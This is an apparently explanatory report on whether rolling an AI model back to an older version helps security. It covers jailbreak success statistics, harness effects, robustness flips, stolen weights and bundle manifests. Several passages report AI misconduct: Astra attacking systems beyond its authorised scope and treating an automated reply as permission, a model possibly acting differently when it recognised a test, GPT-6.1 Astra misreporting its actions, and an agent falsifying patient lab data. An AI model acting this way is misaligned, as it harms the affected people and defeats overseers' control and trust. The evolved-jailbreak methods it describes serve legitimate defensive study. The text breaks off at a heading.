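AISI's network simulations show that checkpoints with the same model name can have different test results. The simulations measure capability, not robustness, because AISI told the model to attack and recorded how far it got. They therefore don't show whether the newer Mythos checkpoint is easier or harder to trick than the older one.

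Test results also depend on the budget. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens in each network simulation, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says that this understates what the models can do. Similarly, if an adversarial tester stops after an hour and a working attack takes three hours to find, the test record will show no successes.

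### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that passes a test to a model, returns its answers and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model can still see. It can have a very large effect on the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores for the same OpenAI model under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

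| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best scores were 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other, reached at different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 45 points when both use high effort and 36 when both use maximum effort. Effort made almost no difference in one harness but a great difference in the Standard harness. The model did twice as well there with no reasoning as with low effort, so nobody could correct for a missing effort label by assuming that a higher setting gives a higher score.

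*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, describes how journalists soon compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without naming the harnesses. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW says its own launch report made the same comparison without this caveat. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

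ARC-AGI-3 has no attacker, so neither score measures robustness. But real products have similar settings, and the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning accidentally changed one. An attack that builds up over many messages could succeed more or less often depending on how much of the conversation the software keeps, though this is an inference because ARC Prize tested only puzzles.

### Tests with the defences switched off

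Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI also tested whether it would attack targets without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity.

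This test measures what a model does on its own initiative while it works on a task. It doesn't measure resistance to attack, since no outsider was trying to trick the model. The 29.2 per cent rate also doesn't describe the product that customers use, which has its filters on.

Testers have good reasons to switch filters off. In an account of other tests, OpenAI says AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". An operator planning a rollback would like results both with the filters on and with them off. With both, an engineer can estimate what will happen behind a weaker filter, as in the earlier example of models A and B. An engineer who has only the filtered result can't tell how much of the system's safety came from the filter. A refusal test covers only the refusals a model learned in training. OpenAI describes these as one of several layers in its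 protection against cyber abuse, which also include classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse.

The wording of a test matters too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. Recording both versions as "the supply-chain test" would mix results from two sets of instructions. Labelling them separately would not address what AISI regards as the main limitation, that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

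A mistake in the set-up can make a test easier than intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. An error in the network's router had given both models more access at the start than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching. AISI plans to correct the starting position in later versions. A lower score on one of those versions might only mean that the test had become harder, so anyone comparing two scores will need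 to know which version each came from.

### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Even a perfectly labelled result is an estimate. If the true attack success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a true rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A system with a higher rate would therefore withstand all 300 attempts less than one time in twenty, which is why the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent.

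When no attempts succeed, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 30 attempts it is about 10 per cent, and bringing it down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. April's clean result is therefore compatible with a success rate just under 1 per cent. At that rate, if the shop's system faced 10,000 attacks in a month, nearly 100 could succeed.

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the testers wrote 10 attacks and tried 30 small rewordings of each. If the rewordings of an attack always succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only 10 attempts, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. Similarly, running one prompt with many random seeds gives a good estimate of how often that prompt works, but hardly any information about other prompts. The record should therefore list the number of different attacks separately from the number of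 repeats.

When some attacks succeed, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate. For 12 successes in 400 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.5 to 5 per cent. Small tests are much less precise. For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, 3 of 10 gives an interval of 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 of 10 gives 26 to 88 per cent.

These intervals overlap heavily, but comparing the checkpoints directly is more informative. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable and those successes fell at random among the attempts, one checkpoint would beat the other by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The difference on The Last Ones is therefore not clear evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be, because it also did better on Cooling Tower. If the true success rates were 30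 and 60 per cent, testers would need about 42 attempts on each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A small test can show a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its success rate is at least 78 per cent, with the same 95 per cent confidence, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Operators comparing an old version with a new one will rarely see a gap this wide. If one version had 2 successes in 100 attempts and the other had 4, the test would give them almost no reason to prefer either.

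### Attackers who keep trying

An attack success rate is an average over attempts, but an attacker usually needs only one success. At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts the chance is 95 per cent, so the attacker will probably find a weakness that, by the earlier calculation, testers could only just have missed in the same number of attempts.

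A real attacker's attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure. An average attack success rate of 1 per cent might mean that each of 100 kinds of attack works one time in a hundred, or that 99 kinds never work and one always does. Testers who choose attacks at random get the same average in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who discovers the working attack can use it every time and publish it for others. Two versions of a model with the same rate can also fail on different inputs, so a rollback may create new openings even if the average stays the same.

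The effort needed to find a working attack is a more useful measure of this danger. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, summarises two years of AISI's testing. According to this summary, AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

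Several hours is an obstacle to a casual user, but not to an attacker with a week to spare. Alongside the average over single attempts, a test record could include how long skilled testers searched, whether they found an attack that works repeatedly, and what share of their goals they reached within, say, 100 attempts at each. These results don't set an upper limit on what a better attacker could do, but they are better evidence of it than the average.

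### When a result expires

A clean adversarial test result from April covers only the attacks the testers tried, so the same weights and defence settings may still fail in October against an attack developed in July.

A high score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who has studied its defences. New attacks often defeat defences that looked strong in earlier tests. In adaptive testing, researchers study how a published defence works and design attacks for it instead of running a fixed list, and many published defences have failed under this kind of testing. Nicolae and colleagues cite an example from 2018, a paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner about circumventing defences that give a false sense of security. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

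A failed test result stays valid longer than a passed one. If an attack beat a bundle in April, it will normally beat the same bundle in October, so an operator can use an old record to reject a version without any new test. To accept a version, the operator has to run the attacks that have appeared since April, and should repeat a sample of the old ones to check that the restored bundle still behaves as it did. If the sample gives a different result, the bundle, the harness or the grader has changed, and the old record no longer applies.

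Attackers' tools also improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network simulation, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If testers used an AI system to search for attacks, its version belongs in the record, because the same budget may buy a stronger attacker six months later. The Zero Energy results come from attacks on networks, so applying them to attacks on a model's filters is an inference.

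After those results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The advice was about company networks. Attackers' capabilities had changed even where the networks had not, and the same reasoning applies to test records for models. A fixed cut-off date is easy to apply but can be wrong. A record from last week is out of date if somebody published a new attack yesterday, and an older one may still be sound for a system that few people can reach.

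The published interpretation of a result can also change. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, on 3 September and revised it on 9 September. The change log adds a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An operator who saved the first edition would have the results without that caution, so a record should identify the edition of any outside report it relies on.

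### Retesting in an emergency

There may not be time to test a model before rolling back during an attack. Each hour of testing keeps the faulty version in service for another hour, and the NSA and its partners want rollback to be quick. This is a real problem for tests of agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At $168 each, 300 such runs would cost about $50,000, and about half would still be going after 15 hours even if the testers started them all at once.

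Most tests of a chatbot are far shorter, and an engineer may need only a few attempts to answer the most urgent question, which is whether the old version is also vulnerable to a new attack. Suppose the attack succeeds against the current version four times in ten. If the old version were equally vulnerable, ten independent attempts would all fail only 0.6 per cent of the time. A single success shows that the old version has the weakness too, so the engineer learns within minutes that restoring it may not help.

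A slightly larger priority suite can catch other serious faults. It might contain 50 attempts, drawn from the attack that caused the emergency, the strongest attacks published since April and a few old ones as a check on the bundle. If the true success rate across such attempts were 10 per cent, the suite would have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all 50 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6 per cent. That would justify choosing the old version over one that fails 40 per cent of the time, but not over one that fails 2 per cent of the time. The operator should then run the full suite while the service has fewer tools or tighter limits, and should decide beforehand which result would take the old version out of service again.

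Testers can also shorten the full suite. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that ends a series of runs when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent. The paper behind it, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that reduction for an evaluation with 200 items and 10 repeats of each, which leaves 60 to 860 of the 2,000 planned runs.

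Early stopping suits adversarial tests less well than the benchmarks AISI names, which test mathematics, science and writing, where a model usually succeeds fairly often. When the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, the tool requires more data, because one rare success may be what the tester is looking for. No stopping rule can show that the rate is below 1 per cent from 40 failed attacks alone. Early stopping saves the most time when the old version is vulnerable, because several successful attacks in the first 20 attempts are enough to reject it.

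Operators can also do most of the testing before an emergency. Whenever they add an attack to the current version's test suite, they can also run it on the version they would fall back on and store the result with that version's weights and settings. In an emergency, they then only need to test the new attack. If even ten attempts would take too long, they can still remove a tool or take the service offline while the test runs, without relying on an old result.

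## Is the older version really the safer one?

Suppose the shop's engineers have tested two versions of the support system with the same 1,000 attacks, and 40 succeeded against version 6 and 30 against version 7. Version 7 did better overall, but to judge whether rolling back would help, the engineers need to know which attacks succeeded against each version. If all 30 that succeeded against version 7 also succeeded against version 6, rolling back stops none of them. If the two sets don't overlap, an operator who rolls back to stop one attack also stops the other 29, but exposes the system to 40 that version 7 stopped.

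### Robustness negative flips

A negative flip is an input that an old model handles correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input on which the replaced model withstood attack and its replacement does not. For *m* test inputs, the rate is:

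*RNF rate = (1/m) × Σⱼ 1[ old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]*

Here *yⱼ* is the correct answer for input *j*, and the square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The attacker makes two altered versions of the input, *x′ⱼ* to defeat the old model and *x″ⱼ* to defeat the new one.

The formula needs two altered inputs because an attack program adjusts an input until one particular model fails, so the result is fitted to that model's weaknesses. If testers made their attacks against the old model and replayed them on the new one, the new model would look robust largely because nobody had designed attacks against it. In a rollback, the same mistake favours the old version. For example, an engineer might take attacks that beat version 7, run them on version 6, and see most of them fail.

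*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Mitra attacked four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an evolutionary search, which disguised 400 harmful requests using strategies such as role play and encodings such as Base64. Over 200 rounds, the search varied the attacks and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and subject. Mitra then replayed the attacks evolved for each model on the other three. Replayed attacks produced harmful replies in 4.7 to 7.9 per cent of cases on Gemma 1 and 4.5 to 6.7 per cent on Gemma 3, so the two models look about equally robust. But attacks evolved specifically for each model succeeded in 21.3 per cent of cases on Gemma 1 and 33.7 per cent on Gemma 3.

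If the attack that beat version 7 fails ten times out of ten against version 6 in a quick emergency test, the engineer has learned only that the attack doesn't work in its present form. An attacker may need just an afternoon to adapt it. A better test gives the testers, or their attack software, some time to develop attacks against version 6 itself.

### What seven image classifiers show

Angioni and colleagues took seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack, and ranked them from M1, the least robust, to M7, the most. They tested all seven on 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They attacked the models with AutoPGD, which alters the pixels in up to 50 steps, using calculations of which changes most increase a model's error. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered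 picture looks almost the same to a person.

They then compared every possible pair of models, as if an operator had replaced one with the other. Even when the new model was more robust on average, it failed under attack on some images that the old model had classified correctly under attack. These made up roughly 2 to 6 per cent of all 2,000 images. The table shows four of these updates. Robust error is the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack. The image counts are calculated from the published percentages.

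| Update | Robust error, old model | Robust error, new model | Images the update loses | Images the update gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 126 | 144 |
| M4 to M5 | 40.90% | 40.65% | 109 | 114 |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 99 | 178 |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 65 | 214 |

Replacing M3 with M5 lowers the robust error by 0.9 points, or 18 images. The outcome under attack changes for 270 images, including 126 on which M3 withstood attack and M5 does not. Those 126 are 6.30 per cent of the test set and 10.8 per cent of the 1,169 images on which M3 withstood attack.

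If the operator rolls back from M5 to M3, the system regains the 126 images and loses the 144, so the rollback causes robustness negative flips on 7.20 per cent of the test set. A rollback is an update with regressions, and it needs the same tests as any other update. The net loss also varies a great deal. Going back from M7 to M1 would regain 65 images and lose 214, which is hard to justify unless attackers are using those 65. Between M4 and M5 the averages differ by only five images, so the choice depends almost entirely on which attacks the operator expects.

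The experiment may overstate how often flips occur between releases of one product, for two reasons. First, different research groups built the seven classifiers with different designs, while an operator's versions 6 and 7 usually share most of their training. Second, a model counted as having withstood attack if AutoPGD found no successful attack in 50 steps. A search can succeed from one starting point and fail from another, so some flips may come from the attack rather than the models. Repeating the attack on one model from several starting points would show how many.

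Angioni and colleagues also tried to remove the flips through training. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the newer, more robust model and trains it for 12 more passes through 40,000 images, attacking the images as it goes. The training penalises wrong answers, departures from the newer model's outputs, and departures from the old model's outputs on images where the old model withstands attack.

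The gain was small. RCAT lowered the average flip rate by 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four images in 2,000, across the ten updates with the most flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. It raised the rate in three of the ten. It also increased robust error by an average of 0.29 points, though ordinary accuracy improved.

An earlier method that tries to prevent only ordinary negative flips did far more damage, raising the robustness flip rate by 11 points on average. In the update from M2 to M5, it cut error on normal pictures from 12.89 to 5.35 per cent, but robust error rose from 40.65 to 84.05 per cent. A developer who checked only the normal pictures would have approved that release. All these results come from image classifiers. The researchers expect similar flips in malware and spam detection but did not test for them.

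### Successive language models

Researchers have counted negative flips in language models on ordinary tasks and compared average attack success rates between versions. Neither kind of study measures robustness negative flips directly, so the figures for image classifiers can't be assumed to apply to chatbots.

Flips are common on ordinary tasks. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in updates within the Llama and Phi model families, at rates above 60 per cent in the worst cases, and they were more common when the two versions performed similarly. It also describes a small add-on, trained for compatibility with the old model, that reduced flips while keeping most of the improvement. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu give an example in which Qwen2.5 correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor,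 Qwen3, names the howler monkey. In each of the five updates they studied within a model family, the new model failed at least 8 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems its predecessor had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that an operator could compute while the system runs. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. Some of these signals worked well enough to support a trial of selective fallback, in which the software sends only the risky requests to the old model.

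Selective fallback is a compromise between rolling back and keeping the newer version, but an attacker could exploit it. Both versions remain in service, so anyone who learns how the software chooses between them can direct an attack to the one that fails. This weakness is inferred, because Sheng and Lu tested only ordinary questions.

The main evidence against rolling back is that newer language models are generally harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 jailbreak methods, tested on 12 Llama and GPT models, succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within a single family. However, smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions. An older, weaker model might look safer than a newer one for the same reason, but an attacker could get round that by writing simpler instructions.

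There are exceptions to the trend. Mitra's results for the four Gemma generations, averaged over three runs of the search on each model, include these attack success rates:

| Subject of the attack | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
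| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

An operator running Gemma 3 would have had a good case for returning to Gemma 2, although copyright attacks would probably have succeeded more often. An operator running Gemma 4 should rarely go back unless misinformation is the main worry, since misinformation attacks succeeded about seven times as often on Gemma 4 as on Gemma 1. Mitra treats the overall pattern as only an indication. Every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. The rates for single subjects are even less certain. A small language model classified replies as harmful or not, and a larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts that Mitra rechecked.

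The risk also depends on how far back an operator goes. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines harmless tasks that involve harmful material, such as translating a violent text. By its measure, rolling OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo back from the January 2024 version to the November 2023 version would have reduced the risk of misuse, but going back to the June 2023 version would have increased it. The November version also ranked lowest for general performance, so choosing it would have made the model less useful to ordinary users. *PandaGuard* (2025) likewise found that the newer Qwen3 models could be easier to attack than Qwen2.5.

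Some risks don't involve an attacker. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure to meet a target. In one scenario, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and recorded this as a data-quality correction.

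Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors in 40 such scenarios. The rate of misconduct rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. In three other families the misconduct became clearly less severe, though its frequency didn't clearly change.

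### A newer model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, before the newer model had reached any customers. After internal tests, it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model sometimes went beyond its task without checking with the user.

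The other failure was in honesty. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 about which actions it had taken. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports one improvement. Jain said the new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less easily on hard tasks. The article describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits.

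OpenAI declined an update when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That is easier than a rollback, because the model had never been in public service and there were no customers to move. The next step may be a fix forward, since Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI may train the model's base further and build later models from it.

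The case shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor in ways that matter for security, but the public evidence is limited. The press accounts rely largely on one *Wall Street Journal* report and Jain's remarks, and they give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither the tests they describe nor the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain tests measure resistance to attack.

The previous update in the same line also had mixed results. According to Origo, OpenAI's documentation shows GPT-6 Astra keeping to more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did much worse than Sol in the institute's supply-chain simulations. It also did worse than the older GPT-5.5, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. An operator choosing between Astra and Sol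 would therefore get opposite answers from OpenAI's documentation and the institute's simulations.

### Old weaknesses and stolen weights

A new release often fixes security weaknesses, and a rollback undoes all of those fixes. If version 7 fixed three known weaknesses and introduced one, returning to version 6 removes the new weakness but brings back the other three. Attackers may also know about those three, because researchers publish attacks and developers announce what they have fixed.

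The danger is greater if somebody has copied the old weights. An attacker who has them can run the model privately, without the rate limits and monitoring on the shop's website. The attacker can then make millions of attempts and calculate exactly which changes to an input have the most effect, and the operator sees nothing until the finished attack arrives.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies an owner who replaces an image classifier each time an intruder steals it. The thief can't see the replacement but can build attacks on the stolen version and try them on the new one. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was made for is said to transfer. Changing the random starting values or the order of the training data does little to prevent this, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses.

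Ding and colleagues therefore added a different set of artificial images to the training data for each version, so that the versions would make different mistakes. They trained 50 candidates for each of three tasks and selected eight one at a time, each time choosing the candidate that best withstood attacks built from the versions already selected. Attacks built from one version succeeded on another in 19 per cent of cases for everyday objects, 13 per cent for skin lesions and 2 per cent for faces.

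An attacker who had stolen every earlier version did much better. In the everyday-objects task, attacks built from the first seven versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2 per cent of the time. An input filter that recognises attacks made on earlier versions cut this to 22.5 per cent. Restoring one of these models without its filter would remove most of the protection.

The experiment also shows why a stolen version should stay out of service. The researchers tested a replacement with 1,000 attacks that had all succeeded on the stolen version, so all 1,000 would work again if the owner put that version back. Neighbouring versions in the registry may be unsafe too. Developers often make version 7 by training version 6 further, so attacks that a thief builds using version 6 may also work on version 7.

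Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices the theft, either through intrusion detection or by tracing harmful errors back to the stolen model. An owner who misses the theft will keep treating the old version as a safe fallback. If the weights are openly published, attackers don't need to steal them. They can download both the old version and the current one, so rolling back gives them no new access.

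Their method suggests an alternative to rollback: training replacements in advance and keeping them in reserve. Swapping one in is as fast as a rollback, but attackers have had no contact with the new version. Ding and colleagues recommend this because neither leaving a stolen model running nor taking the service offline is attractive. However, they trained fairly small image classifiers. It is unknown whether the method works on a large language model, and few operators could afford to train spare versions of one.

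### How ordinary software blocks downgrades

Software engineers have long treated a forced return to an old version as a form of attack. An old release still carries its publisher's valid signature, so a computer that checks only signatures will accept it. Someone who controls a download server can offer an old release and then exploit a hole that the publisher has since fixed. Checking the file's hash doesn't help either, because the old file is exactly what the publisher released.

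The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, deals with this by having the publisher sign numbered lists of the current files. Each computer stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any list with a lower one, so an attacker can't roll it back by resending an old list. The lists also expire, which stops an attacker from keeping a computer on an old list forever by blocking new ones. Because the numbering rule applies to the lists and not to the files, the publisher can still go back deliberately by signing a new list, say list 58, that points to the files from list 51.

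Phones and other devices often have a stricter rule in their firmware, the software that starts the machine. They store a minimum version number that can only go up. In Android's Verified Boot, each system image carries a "rollback index", and the phone won't start an image whose index is below the stored minimum. Manufacturers can choose to raise the index only when a release fixes a serious security flaw. The disadvantage is that once the minimum goes up, the manufacturer can fix faulty firmware only by issuing a newer release, so it makes sense to raise the minimum only after the new version has run successfully.

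An operator could set a minimum permitted version for models in the same way. This is an analogy with ordinary software, and experience with models may show problems that it misses. The operator would need:

- A security number on each bundle, separate from the product version. It would cover the filters as well as the weights, since an old model may be acceptable behind a strict filter and unacceptable behind a relaxed one.
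- Written reasons for raising the minimum, such as stolen weights, poisoned training data, or an attack that succeeds against the old bundle above an agreed rate.
- A check on the servers that load the model. An intruder who takes over the registry could otherwise relabel an old version or lower the minimum.
- A way for named people to make an exception, with their reasons on record.

Choosing the rate is harder than for firmware because a model's weakness is a matter of degree, whereas a hole in firmware is usually either open or closed. The results for M3 and M5 show a deeper problem. Each model withstands attacks that beat the other, so no single number can rank them correctly. A list of barred bundles, with the reason for each, would describe such cases more accurately than a minimum does.

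A minimum allowed version would also reduce a risk in automated rollback. If software returns to the previous version whenever errors exceed some limit, an attacker who prefers that version can try to cause errors. With a minimum, the software can't roll back to anything older than the minimum version, however many errors the attacker causes.

### The case for going back

The best argument for rollback is speed. The old bundle already exists, so engineers can load it as soon as they have found and checked it. Repairing the weights takes new training and then a full round of tests, and the faulty version may be doing harm in the meantime.

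Longer use is a weaker argument for the old version. After six months with version 6, the operator's staff know how it tends to behave, and they have probably adjusted the filters to block the attacks that outsiders found. Nobody knows a version released last week that well. But attackers have also had six months to study version 6. Longer use is therefore a reason to prefer the old version mainly when the operator restores the defences along with the weights, and when nobody has copied those weights.

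An example with invented figures combines the two arguments. The shop faces 1,000 attacks a day, of which 4 per cent succeed against version 7 and 1 per cent against version 6. A repaired version will be ready in ten days. Staying with version 7 until then would mean 400 successful attacks, and going back to version 6 would mean 100.

But suppose attackers study version 6 once it returns, and eventually 6 per cent of their attempts succeed. If they take two days to reach that rate, the rollback leads to 2 × 10 + 8 × 60, or 500 successes, which is worse than doing nothing. If they take eight days, it leads to 200. The rollback breaks even with doing nothing at four days. A rollback is therefore most useful as a short measure that gives engineers time to finish the repair, and it quickly loses its value against attackers who already know the old version.

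The calculation treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. If one version's failures produce rude replies and the other's produce fraudulent refunds, the operator has to compare the damage rather than the number of successful attacks.

### Choosing between rollback, fix forward and withdrawal

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The fault is new in the current version; the old bundle is complete and its test results still apply; attacks adapted to the old version mostly fail; a repair will take longer than the emergency allows | Attackers hold the old weights; the old version has serious weaknesses that later releases repaired; it learned from the same poisoned data |
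| Fix forward | The old version shares the weakness; the fault is in a prompt, filter or permission that engineers can correct quickly; tighter defences can limit the damage meanwhile | The repair needs long training and harm is continuing; there is no time to test the repair |
| Withdraw all or part of the service | No available version passes the tests; nobody knows when the poisoning or tampering began; a single success could cause harm that the operator can't undo | People depend on the service for something urgent and have no substitute |

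Operators can combine these responses, and they should usually start with whichever limits harm fastest. If attackers are getting refunds through version 7, the shop can switch off the refund tool within minutes, before anyone decides which model is better. Testers can then spend an hour attacking version 6 again. If it resists the attacks, the shop can restore it with the filters that belong to that version and use it to answer ordinary questions, while staff handle refunds by hand and engineers repair version 7.

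If version 6 fails the test, version 7 stays in service without the tool. The shop loses an hour of testing and its customers lose some convenience, but the shop avoids moving everyone to a version that attackers can beat just as easily.

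## How can weights, defence settings and test results be tied together?

To restore version 6 with the right filters, the shop's engineers need to know which filters belong to it and which tests covered the two together. They can record this by hashing every part of the bundle, listing the hashes in one file called a manifest, and then hashing the manifest. The manifest's hash identifies the whole bundle, so testers can use it to state exactly what they tested.

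### One hash for the whole bundle

The manifest for version 6 might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
{
  "weights, file 1":       "sha256:41aa",
  "weights, file 2":       "sha256:9d07",
  "tokenizer":             "sha256:c2e8",
  "system prompt":         "sha256:5b13",
  "input filter, model":   "sha256:e07c",
  "input filter, settings":"sha256:1f94",
  "monitor":               "sha256:6ad0",
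  "tool permissions":      "sha256:83d5",
  "rate limits":           "sha256:2b7e",
  "serving software":      "sha256:a6b2",
  "serving settings":      "sha256:30ce"
}
```

Suppose a manifest lists hashes of the system prompt, the tokenizer (the file used to split text into tokens) and other parts, computed with SHA-256, a standard hashing method. The manifest's own hash is b6f0. If an engineer changes one word of the system prompt, the prompt's hash changes, which changes the manifest and its hash. The team can detect the change from the manifest's hash, then compare the two manifests line by line to find which part changed.

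A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, so two settings files with the same content in a different order have different hashes. The operator's software should therefore always write settings in the same order. The manifest above leaves out the release number and date so that two engineers who assemble the same parts get the same hash. It should also leave out passwords and access keys, because they change often and don't belong in an archive.

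Some parts of the bundle, such as a list of blocked senders, are meant to change every day. The operator can hash the list, which creates a new bundle each day, or hash only the program that compiles it, which leaves the list's contents out of the record. The second choice is usually more practical, as long as somebody writes down what the hash leaves out. A company that uses a model through another firm's interface has a larger gap in its record, because it can't hash weights it doesn't hold. It can only record the date and the provider's name for the model, and trust that the provider hasn't changed the model under that name.

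Signing software already does much of this for model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The format lists the hash of every file and puts one digital signature over the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so signing a model doesn't alter it.

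In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind the format, explained that the software treats a model as a collection of files in a directory. It could therefore sign other things, such as the instruction files that agents read, with almost no change. An operator could also put the system prompt, filter settings and tool permissions in the directory with the weights and sign them all together. Maruseac did not discuss filters, so this use is an inference from how the software works.

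### Why test results stay outside the hash

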